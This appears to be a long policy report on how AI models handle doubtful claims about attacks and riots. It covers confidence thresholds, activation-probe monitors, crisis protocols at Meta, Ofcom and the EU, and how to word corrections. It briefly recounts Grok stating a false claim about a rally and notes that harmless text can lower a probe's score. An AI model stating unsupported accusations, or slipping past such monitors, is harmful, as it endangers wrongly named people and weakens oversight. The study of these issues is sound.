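A threshold has no effect unless the model applies it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them how many points they would gain for a correct answer or lose for a wrong one. Declining always scored zero. In two of the four main settings, a wrong answer lost many more points than a correct one gained. In the other two, even a random guess gained points on average, so a model should never have declined.

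The table shows the average results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

| Points for a right / wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score, points not mentioned | Score, points stated | Score, three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
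| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Telling the models about the penalty hardly changed their scores. In an extra test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should have declined every question. They declined between 6% and 42%. When Wu and colleagues offered the same choice as a pure gamble, without the science questions, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out the odds, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

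The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers split the task into three prompts. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and then compared the expected gain with the expected loss. This helped a great deal where the penalty for errors was high, though the average score on these hard questions was still worse than not answering at all. Listing the same three steps in one prompt did not reliably help. Where guessing was worthwhile, the separate prompts made the scores slightly worse, because the models declined questions they should have answered. One model was 95% confident, which was enough to justify answering even with the penalty of 8, but it declined because the possible loss looked so large. An assistant that reasons loosely about danger could make the same mistake and withhold a well-supported fact.

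These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still far too rarely. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always answered "I don't know".

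Scores improved when the models answered each question twice and gave a final answer only if the two agreed. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. This check works because invented facts tend to vary from one attempt to the next. It won't catch a rumour, because an assistant that retrieves the same false posts twice will give the same false name twice.

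### Thresholds that nobody set

Models also behave as if they had a threshold when nobody has given them one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options. They then repeated the questions but let the models decline, and found the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline. This threshold was 38.6% for Gemma 3 27B (a fairly small model from Google), 74.2% for DeepSeek's much larger model, and about 77% for GPT-4o.

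All the models had the same prompt, which included the warning "better to be safe than sorry", so the differences came from the models. A developer who relies on a model's own caution may therefore get very different behaviour after switching models. GPT-4o was still unreliable despite its high figure, since 31% of the answers it gave were wrong.

There is good evidence that confidence drives whether a model answers or declines a question. Researchers changed Gemma's internal activity to resemble its activity when more or less confident. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7% at the high-confidence extreme. A threshold rule therefore has an internal measure of confidence to act on.

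In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models which threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. A model that is 80% confident and follows the instruction exactly should switch from answering to declining when the threshold passes 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Gemma at about 54% and GPT-4o at about 46%. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, since a ten-point rise in confidence offset only a 6.6-point rise in the threshold. GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight, with a ten-point rise offsetting 18 points, but it also had a strong general tendency to decline.

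The switch from answering to declining was also gradual. The fitted equations imply that GPT-4o would still answer about 27% of the time when the stated threshold was 31 points above its switching point. They also imply that, at a threshold of 98%, both GPT-4o and Gemma would decline more often than not even if they were completely certain. Simply telling a model to be 98% sure could therefore make it withhold well-established facts too often and still state some weak claims. The wording of the instruction also matters. The first version had almost no effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to generate twenty paraphrases to find one that worked well.

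Together, these experiments favour keeping the decision to state a claim out of the prompt that writes the answer. One step can estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and ordinary software can then compare the estimate with the threshold. The estimate needs to come first, because Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured after the instruction already reflected the threshold. If a developer tells the model how dangerous the moment is and then asks for a probability, the stakes may affect the estimate, and changing the threshold with the stakes is honest only if the estimate doesn't change with them.

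### From a quiz to a crisis

All three studies used quiz questions with known answers, and their prompts stated any penalty or threshold the model was meant to apply. Someone who asks who attacked a dance class won't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues leave open how models behave when the risk appears only in ordinary language, such as a description of a patient's health. An assistant in a crisis would have to infer the possible harm from a question that may not mention any danger, while also estimating the probability that its answer is correct.

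A developer can take over most of the first task by fixing the harm figures in advance. The figures will be uncertain, which raises the threshold. If a false claim is equally likely to cause 20 or 500 units of harm, h should be the average, 260. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is then above 0.99, much closer to the threshold for the worse case than to the 0.94 for the milder one.

The probability is harder to estimate. Confidence on a quiz mostly reflects how well a model remembers a fact, whereas after an attack it has to judge posts and news reports that may copy each other. Good calibration on quizzes therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration after an attack. Calibration near certainty is also hard to check. Among a hundred claims that an assistant puts at 98%, about two should be false. If five are, its error rate may be more than double what it should be, or it may just have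 been unlucky. Telling which could take thousands more cases, and dangerous moments don't provide that many.

Developers could get a better starting estimate from past attacks by counting how often the first name to trend on social media was right, how often unnamed officials were right, and how often the police named the right person. These frequencies would be rough, and the cases would differ. But if the first name to trend has usually been wrong, an assistant should not give the next one a 98% chance of being right just because thousands of posts repeat it.

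## Recognising a dangerous moment, and deciding when it has passed

An attack or a viral video can make a false accusation far more dangerous within hours. A developer can set the higher thresholds in advance, but the system still needs a way to detect when they should apply. Software can look for signs of danger in the conversation, or monitor news and social media for them. The developer can also leave the decision to people, as social media companies and regulators have mostly done.

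### Reading the conversation

A second language model can read every conversation and judge whether it looks dangerous. This can work fairly well, but it takes a lot of computation. An *activation probe* takes much less. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The assistant already computes the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no extra computation.

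In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For training data, the researchers used GPT-4o to generate high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages a user might send in each, varying the language, length and tone. They removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label, because a probe could have learned to detect those words rather than the stakes.

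The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes' average AUROC, a standard measure, was above 0.91, which means that a probe will score a random high-stakes conversation higher than a random low-stakes one about 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models did about as well but used roughly a million times as much computation, and the largest ones did somewhat better.

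The results look weaker when false alarms have to be rare. When set to flag only 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that the probes and most of the other monitors should not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". Harmless text could make the score too low, as it did when a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary was followed by instructions for harassing people on the street. A user who asks for a summary of the day's news and adds "and who was the shooter?" might get past a probe in the same way.

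"High stakes" in this study is much broader than escalation risk. It covers medical and investment advice, and the training examples include a complaint about safety on a building site. A wrong answer about chest pain can kill the person who asked without provoking violence against anyone else, so a developer would have to train a separate probe for escalation risk. This need not be a large project, because as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved its performance. Labelling the examples correctly would be harder. GPT-4o labelled the data in the study, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with it, but nobody can tell from reading a conversation whether it would have contributed to a riot.

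A probe is also limited to what the model has learned and the text it is processing. A model with a knowledge cutoff before September 2025 would not connect the question "Who is Hunter Kozak?" with the shooting of Charlie Kirk. Once the assistant has searched, that text includes articles about the shooting, which the probe can detect, so the probe should run after retrieval as well as before. That won't help if the assistant decides not to search, as ChatGPT probably did on the morning of the Maduro raid.

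### Why most flags are wrong

Half the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' tests were high-stakes. In ordinary use, very few questions concern a dangerous event, so a much larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of a million queries concern such an event, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 950 dangerous queries and 19,980 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in twenty will be right, although both error rates look low.

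An assistant that refused all flagged questions would turn away almost 20,000 people with harmless questions to be careful with 950. A flag should instead trigger another search and a check on where the claims come from. Then a false flag takes a few seconds and some computing, and the person with the food delivery still gets an answer.

Part of this extra checking can be a second stage, in which a larger model reads the flagged queries together with fresh search results. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones:

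| | Dangerous event | Other questions | Share that concern a dangerous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The larger model reads only about 2% of the queries, and the false alarms fall from 19,980 to 999. However, the system now misses 145 of the 1,000 dangerous queries instead of 50. The drop in false alarms depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the same words mislead the larger model and it confirms half of the false flags, 9,990 false alarms remain, and only 8% of the confirmed flags are correct.

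McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that the probe and the language model make different mistakes. They sent the cases the probe was least sure about to a language model and averaged the two scores. Even a model that did worse than the probe on its own improved the combined result. In one version, sending 40% of the conversations to a medium-sized model worked as well as having that model read all of them. But they treated the cases closest to the median score as the uncertain ones, which makes sense only when about half of the conversations are high-stakes. When one in a thousand is dangerous, nearly everything around the median is harmless, and it would be better to send the model the conversations with the highest scores.

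If 100,000 of the million queries on the day of a major attack concern the attack, the same detector flags 95,000 of them and 18,000 others, so 84% of its flags are right. In this example, knowing that an attack has happened raises the share of correct flags more than the second stage did on a quiet day.

### Ranking claims by the harm they could do

Extra checking takes time, so the system may have to choose which claims to check first, as professional fact-checkers do. *Misinformation as a Harm* (2024), by Connie Moon Sehat and colleagues, draws on interviews with 23 fact-checkers around the world. Potential harm was central to their choices, but they usually judged it case by case, without a set procedure. The paper proposes a list of questions about five things: whether a claim divides people, whether it leads them to act, how believable it is, how likely it is to spread, and whether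 it exploits a vulnerable audience.

Social media companies rank material on a larger scale. Meta scores posts by their severity, virality and likelihood of breaking the rules, and the score determines how soon a human reviewer sees them. Full Fact has asked the British regulator, Ofcom, to recommend a similar fast track for high-risk posts in systems like Community Notes.

For an assistant, the most useful of the five questions is probably whether a claim leads people to act. "The attacker worshipped at the mosque on this street" gives angry readers a place to target, whereas "the police have a suspect" does not. The ranking should affect only which claims the assistant checks first and how thoroughly it checks them, not how likely it thinks they are to be true.

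Some accusations are always dangerous in certain places. In Pakistan, an accusation of blasphemy can get someone killed even when nothing else is in the news. After a recommendation from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta trained its reviewers with regional examples of such accusations. An assistant always needs a high threshold of certainty before stating them as fact, because a system that raises its threshold only when it detects unusual activity would miss them.

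### Watching the world

Allport and Postman's formula suggests monitoring the volume of news and posts about an event, as a rough measure of its importance, and the disagreement between reports, as a rough measure of its ambiguity. Software can compare both with their usual levels every few minutes.

In the Southport case, a simple count would have worked, because the false name had spread widely on X several hours before the attack on the mosque. A check for conflicting reports might have failed, because no other name was circulating. The software should also check whether any police force, court or news organisation with its own reporting has confirmed the name. A name that appears in thousands of posts without such confirmation is a warning sign, even if all the posts agree.

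A count of posts about a rumour includes posts that dispute it. The researcher Marc Owen Jones found at least 27 million impressions on X for posts that stated or speculated that the Southport attacker was a Muslim, a migrant, a refugee or a foreigner. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), he also found more than 13 million for posts that denounced such speculation. Counting both kinds matters little for detecting danger, since an argument about an attacker's religion is itself a warning sign, but an assistant cannot tell from the total which side is right.

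A sudden rise in posts or searches about a private person is an especially useful warning sign. Hardly anyone outside their circles had heard of Christi Hill or Hunter Kozak before strangers began to discuss them. Monitoring for such a rise would have detected the search for Kozak's name. It would also pick up lottery winners and new football signings, but an extra search about a footballer does no harm.

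Hate speech also rises sharply, though perhaps too late to serve as a warning. *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025) reported that anti-Muslim slurs on X more than doubled in the ten days after the Southport attack. On British far-right Telegram channels, anti-Muslim hate rose by 276% and anti-migrant hate by 246%. Those ten days include most of the riots, so some of the increase may have followed the violence. Such figures could be more useful for judging whether the danger has passed than for predicting it.

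Developers can use data on unrest to see where tensions are already high. Researchers at ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, record protests and riots from news and other reports, and ACLED releases the data weekly. Weekly data come too late for a crowd that gathers the next evening, but a developer can use them to see which regions have had recent trouble. GDELT, an automated database of world news, updates every fifteen minutes but can record several reports of one incident as several incidents, the same mistake that makes a rumour look well supported.

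None of these sources covers private messages. Nobody outside the conversations could count the kidnapping warnings that spread through WhatsApp in India before the killings in Rainpada. Stockwell's comment to the Oversight Board (*Meta Oversight Board*, 2025) describes services that might help. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send doubtful material to a chatbot for checking, and it handled more than 230,000 submissions about health during the pandemic. Meta ran a similar service on WhatsApp for suspected AI-generated video and audio during India's 2024 elections.

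Stockwell recommends these services as a way for users to check what they receive. They could also show which rumours are spreading in private, often in languages that news monitoring covers badly. An assistant's developer can get the same information from the assistant's own traffic. If hundreds of people in one district suddenly ask about child kidnappers, the developer can notice before any newspaper does, using only the number of questions and their rough location, not the names of the people who asked.

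### Leaving the decision to people

Meta announced its internal procedure for emergencies in August 2022, after a recommendation from the Oversight Board. Its *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) explains that Meta assesses the risk of imminent harm and then chooses specific measures, but gives no criteria for starting or stopping. In its *Violence in Ethiopia*, Meta declined to publish the protocol as a separate policy because the protocol guides staff in using other policies and does not tell users what they may post.

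The 2024 riots tested the protocol. Meta designated the whole of the UK a temporary high-risk location on 6 August, eight days after the Southport stabbing and a week after the attack on the mosque. The riots ended the next day. Until 20 August, Meta removed any call to bring weapons to a location in the UK or to force entry into high-risk places.

The Oversight Board's ruling concerned three Facebook posts that appeared before 6 August. One called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two showed images, probably AI-generated, of a giant man chasing Muslims and of Muslim men chasing a toddler. Users reported all three, but Meta's automated systems left them up, and no human looked at them until the Board took the cases. The Board ruled that Meta should have removed all three and had introduced its crisis measures too late. Acting sooner might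 not have been enough, because Meta's specialists defended the two images when they reviewed them.

Routine fact-checking caught some of the false claims days before Meta recognised the crisis. Fact-checkers rated several posts with the false name as false, and Meta labelled them and showed them to fewer people within hours of their appearance. The Board did not know what share of the false posts the fact-checkers reviewed, so this may have made little difference overall.

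The Board recommended that Meta identify core criteria that would start the protocol immediately. The conditions on Meta's existing list may or may not lead to activation. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta at first promised to consider the idea and mentioned a separate framework that its operations staff had used for protests in Türkiye and the conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025. Staff using that framework look at increases in user reports, whether the usual tools can follow what is happening, and gaps in enforcement. Meta rejected the recommendation in its report for the second half of 2025. It argued that the protocol has to balance speed with consistency and flexibility, and said it had consulted more than 50 experts on the criteria.

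This argument is reasonable when a crisis measure means deleting political speech because of an automatic trigger. It is weaker for an assistant, whose crisis measures are an extra search and a higher threshold for accusations. Users lose little if the trigger goes off by mistake, so software can start these measures at once and a person can cancel them later.

Other protocols have narrower triggers. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack. New Zealand and France then launched the Christchurch Call, under which governments and companies agreed to alert each other and coordinate when terrorist material spreads online. Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which has a Content Incident Protocol for killings filmed by the attacker or an accomplice. GIFCT members share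 digital fingerprints of the footage so that each company can find copies. GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

People can quickly establish whether an attacker has filmed a killing, so this trigger causes little delay or argument. But it would not have covered Southport, where the dangerous material was a false name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) drew lessons from such counter-extremism protocols for the European Union's Digital Services Act, and raised concerns about fundamental rights.

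Article 36 of that act lets the European Commission act in a crisis, which it defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess how they contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols that companies and authorities prepare in advance. The Commission could hardly complete the Article 36 procedure in the day and a half between the Southport stabbing and the attack on the mosque, and a riot in one town would probably not meet the definition of a crisis.

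Britain has chosen to let each company decide. Ofcom began work on a crisis measure in October 2024, according to its *Crisis response protocol criteria and internal assessment methodology*, and announced its decision in June 2026, almost two years after the riots. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK. The threat must also be very likely to have come from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain kinds of illegal content or content harmful to children. The event can be local, or it can happen abroad if it endangers people in Britain.

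Companies covered by the measures should write a protocol, choose indicators and monitor them regularly, such as information from the police, news reports, warnings from other services or a rise in complaints. Once a company determines that a crisis is happening or likely, it should send in a response team "as soon as reasonably practicable". The think tank Demos had asked for a limit of eight hours, citing research that found harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis. Large services should also open a direct line for the police. Ofcom estimates that a large service would spend £4,600 to £10,900 on preparing the protocol, plus the cost of training its team.

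Ofcom said in June that the measures still had to go through Parliament. Under the *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*, they go before Parliament for 40 days and come into force 21 days after Ofcom issues them. Companies that follow the codes count as meeting their legal duties, though they may meet those duties in other ways.

The measures would not solve the problem of an assistant that states a falsehood by mistake. Ofcom excluded misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children as the law defines these terms, so an honest but false claim about who was responsible would usually fall outside the measures. It also left out search services, because it had little evidence that they amplify harmful content in a crisis. The measures cover generative AI services only when they work as services on which users share content with each other. Grok's public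 replies on X are much closer to that description than answers in a private chat are.

Horton reports that the Alan Turing Institute wants the government to set indicators and severity thresholds for AI-related threats during a crisis, and to arrange data-sharing with AI companies in advance. It also wants the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to create channels for companies to warn each other. According to The Independent, the institute suggests that chatbots display a pop-up warning that their results cannot be relied on while an incident is unfolding. This would still require someone or something to determine that an incident is unfolding.

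### What each method would have caught

The table applies the three methods to four cases from earlier sections. Apart from Meta's response to Southport, the entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

| Case | Reading the conversation | Watching the world | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southport, first two days | Would catch questions that mention the stabbing | Would notice within hours | Meta took eight days |
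| Footage of Henry Nowak's arrest | Would catch questions about the officers' names | Would notice the surge in posts about Hill | Staff could have prepared for the sentencing |
| A search for "Hunter Kozak" | Would miss it before retrieval | Would notice the surge in searches | Would cover it if staff had acted after the shooting |
| Kidnapping rumours before Rainpada | Would catch a message that a user pasted in | Might miss it, since the rumours were private | Possible, since mobs had already killed people elsewhere |

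A developer can combine the methods by letting any one of them trigger extra checking. Raising the threshold for a whole event should require more, such as a surge in posts together with the lack of a reliable source. People are most useful for preparing for known dates, adding local dangers that have not reached the news, and stopping false alarms, all of which software handles badly. In each case, the stricter standard can be put into effect through an event notice, which is text about the event in the assistant's standing instructions.

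### Misuse and uneven use

Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared that the government could declare a crisis to restrict speech. Ofcom replied that neither it nor the state could declare one under the measures. A minister can direct Ofcom to issue a notice requiring companies to state publicly how they are responding to a threat. Companies must take the notice into account, but it does not settle whether there is a crisis on their service. Ofcom also rejected the idea of having an independent central body decide this, because no such body can see every service's data around the clock and a crisis may affect one service and not another.

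Governments have gone much further than declaring a crisis. Sri Lanka blocked the main social networks for nine days after the Easter bombings of 2019. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), a study of internet shutdowns in India, found that violent protest tended to increase as a shutdown continued. Officials shut down the internet where they expect trouble, so the shutdowns may not have caused all the increase. But the finding fits the view that people without news turn to rumours, and is a reason to avoid crisis measures that only remove information.

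An assistant's developer can limit the damage from a false or self-serving declaration of a dangerous moment by restricting what the declaration does. It should only raise the standard of evidence for claims about who was responsible, including claims by officials. Under this rule, the Spanish government could have triggered the higher standard after the Madrid bombings in 2004, but could not have made the assistant state that ETA was responsible. If a declaration could also determine the assistant's answer, a government or company could use it to spread its own version of events.

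A developer might have an interest in declaring a crisis when the news is that its own product helped a killer. A public record of when each crisis period began, who started it and why would make such a conflict of interest easier to detect. Ofcom wants companies to record their key decisions and analyse their response afterwards, but they don't have to publish the analysis, and they only have to send it to Ofcom if it asks. An assistant's developer could publish the record once the danger has passed.

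Ofcom also acknowledged that companies may put speed before accuracy and remove lawful religious or political speech. It thought a higher risk of such mistakes was probably proportionate because crises are rare. That defence holds only if companies rarely declare a crisis. A developer that treated every murder and protest as one would always be using its crisis standard.

Uneven use is harder to notice than open abuse. Access Now's *Regulating digital platforms* asks companies to allocate crisis resources by the severity and scale of the threat to human rights, not by market value, and to invest fairly in non-English-speaking countries. A developer that monitors mainly English-language news will notice a stabbing in England long before a series of lynchings in Maharashtra. Assistants also did worst on Hindi news in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, so people in the places monitored least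 may also get the worst answers.

Existing rules can favour one side too. In a ruling on posts about the Syrian conflict, the Oversight Board noted that Meta allowed calls for violence against organisations on its list of dangerous groups but prohibited them against regular armies, whatever either side did. The Board thought this might put users at risk by leaving them with lopsided information, and it asked Meta to include a way of correcting this in its crisis protocol.

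The trigger for an assistant's protocol should depend on features that don't vary with the victim's politics, such as the number of deaths, whether the victim was a public figure, and whether a reliable source has established the motive. A protocol that started after the murder of Charlie Kirk should also have started in June 2025, when a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and people spread rumours about the suspect's politics. A developer can test the protocol on past pairs like this before using it. If it would have activated for only one of the two, the developer should be able to give a reason unrelated to party.

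### When the stricter standard should end

Strict treatment is easy to leave in place, because nobody gets blamed for an accusation the assistant didn't make. Ofcom expects companies to end their crisis response when the criteria no longer apply, or after 90 days at most, and to deal with anything longer through ordinary procedures. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require measures for up to three months and extend them for three more. The Oversight Board asked Meta to reassess the situation repeatedly during a crisis.

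For an assistant, 90 days is a long time to go without a decision. A better rule would end the stricter treatment after, say, two days unless someone renews it and records why. A forgotten restriction would then expire by itself.

If software starts and stops the treatment at the same level of activity, the assistant's answers could keep changing. Suppose the software raises the threshold whenever posts about an event exceed ten times their normal rate. If the rate hovers around that level, the assistant might withhold a motive at ten o'clock, state it at five past and withhold it again at ten past. Engineers avoid this by setting a lower level for stopping. For example, the treatment could start at ten times the normal rate and end only after the rate has stayed below three times normal for two days.

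How much people discuss a case is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Manzi and Rose found that TikTok was still recommending false material about Southport months after the attack. If the stricter treatment had to last until a rumour disappeared, it might never end. Recent violence, threats and calls to gather at a particular place are better reasons to renew it than continued discussion.

The danger and the uncertainty can end at different times. An assistant could have named Axel Rudakubana as the Southport suspect as soon as a judge let the press do so, even though the riots lasted another week. It should state a claim as soon as the claim meets the higher threshold. The case is more awkward when the danger ends first. Suppose the assistant is 93% sure of an attacker's motive, the crisis threshold is 97% and the ordinary one is 90%. When the stricter treatment ends, the assistant will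 begin to state the motive although nobody has learned anything new. It should at least search again first, because if the police and reporters have failed to confirm the motive for weeks, 93% may now be too high.

A dangerous moment can also return. If a developer had started the stricter treatment on the night Henry Nowak died, Ofcom's 90 days would have run out in early March 2026, three months before the footage of the arrest became public and the accusations against Hill began. Charges, verdicts, sentencing hearings, anniversaries and the planned release of recordings can all renew anger. Their dates are often public, so the developer can schedule a new review of the event just before each one.

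## What the answer should say

Once the stricter standard applies, the assistant still has to reply to the person who asked. Health agencies have a similar problem in an epidemic or after a chemical leak, because people want answers before the experts have them. The best-known guide to what to say is Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Barbara Reynolds of the CDC and the communication researcher Matthew Seeger set out the theory in a 2005 article.

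CDC's *CERC* (2018) lists six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first two conflict when nobody knows who carried out an attack. The CDC's solution is for officials to say what is known, what is not, and what people are doing to find out, which they can do within minutes and without guessing. Speed matters because people often come to prefer the first source they hear, and if officials wait, that source may be a post that makes up the attacker's name. An assistant that replies "I can't discuss this" falls into three of the pitfalls the CDC lists, because it delays information, takes a paternalistic attitude and leaves rumours unanswered.

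The method needs some changes for an assistant. The CDC wrote it for agencies with their own experts and investigators, whereas an assistant can only report what others are doing to find out. An assistant should acknowledge the victims in a sentence, but a paragraph of condolence would delay the facts. The CDC also leaves answering rumours mainly to a later phase of a crisis, but the false name in the Southport case was circulating within hours. The agency calls its method evidence-based, and research supports several of the principles, but nobody can test the whole method by rerunning a real emergency with different wording.

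### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often hide doubt because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only this estimate, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

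The table shows the average effects across the four online experiments, compared with giving no uncertainty. The effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Wording | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| "Could be higher or lower" | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

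The range barely reduced trust in the source, while the vague sentence reduced it slightly. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers of a real article rated an unemployment figure of 3.9%. Those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians did not measurably differ from other readers'. In one of the online experiments, which used migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but an admission of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

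In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in twelve countries. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a very wide range, 10% to 34%, slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. A vague statement that the figure was uncertain could lower trust in both.

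When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" or "around" to a number, readers thought the number no less certain. This may be why "appears to be" did so little to weaken Grok's false claim about the London rally.

None of these experiments concerned a crime, and only some of the findings carry over. An answer can give a range for a death toll, such as "at least three, and possibly five", but not for a culprit's identity, and giving odds that a named person did it is itself an accusation. The nearest equivalent to a range is probably to say exactly which fact is missing. Readers can tell how much is unknown from "Police have arrested a man but have not named him", but not from "details are still emerging".

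In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Some loss of trust is therefore desirable, as long as it is trust in the doubtful claim.

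An assistant should attach doubt to the particular claims it is unsure of, rather than show a general warning like the pop-up that the Alan Turing Institute has proposed. In a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe both false and true headlines. Labels on particular false headlines worked better. A banner saying that the assistant may be wrong about the attack would also cast doubt on a police instruction to stay indoors. Such a banner might still be worth having on an assistant that can't tell its good claims from its bad ones.

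### Whether corrections work, and for how long

Correcting a false belief rarely, if ever, strengthens it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives believed more strongly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. This became famous as the "backfire effect", but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it on 52 issues with more than 10,000 Americans and did not find it.

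Porter and Wood later ran 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks of COVID-19 claims in the United States, Britain and Canada also reduced false beliefs, but the effects did not last until later rounds of the survey.

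Conversation may work better than a single article. Stockwell cites the test of DebunkBot, an AI system that argued with about 2,000 people over a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in it fell by about 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. However, the system could draw on years of published evidence about most of these theories, while an assistant has little evidence to use an hour after an attack.

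How long a correction lasts matters less for preventing a riot than for persuading people to accept a vaccine. The attack on the Southport mosque came about a day after the false name appeared, and the riots ended within ten days. Even a correction whose effect faded after two weeks would have lasted through the riots. The assistant would have to repeat it, though, when a trial or an anniversary revived the rumour.

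Corrections work poorly when they leave the event unexplained. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction and still used the cylinders to explain the fire. Readers relied on the cylinders much less if they also learned of another cause, arson. "It wasn't him" is therefore a weak correction until the police can say who it was. Until then, the assistant can provide part of the explanation by stating what is established, such as the arrest of someone else, or by explaining where the false name came from.

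A correction also has to mention the falsehood, which might spread it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested this in three experiments with about 1,700 people. A week after reading a correction of a claim they had never heard, participants held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. The risk seems greater when the claim is about a person. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people headlines about strangers. A question about whether a man had links to the Mafia damaged his image nearly as much as a flat accusation, and even a denial did some damage. Even if a correction has almost no effect on average, a few readers could still go after the person it names. The assistant can safely repeat a false claim about an event to correct it, but it should not name a wrongly accused person unless the user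 already has.

Other people's reactions affect whether anyone passes a correction on. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections drew at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok corrections did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Grok group included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question gives opponents less to attack. We also can't tell from it whether anyone believed Grok. But if an assistant's answer is right, people may be more willing to use it against a rumour than to argue in their own words.

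### Southport and Liverpool

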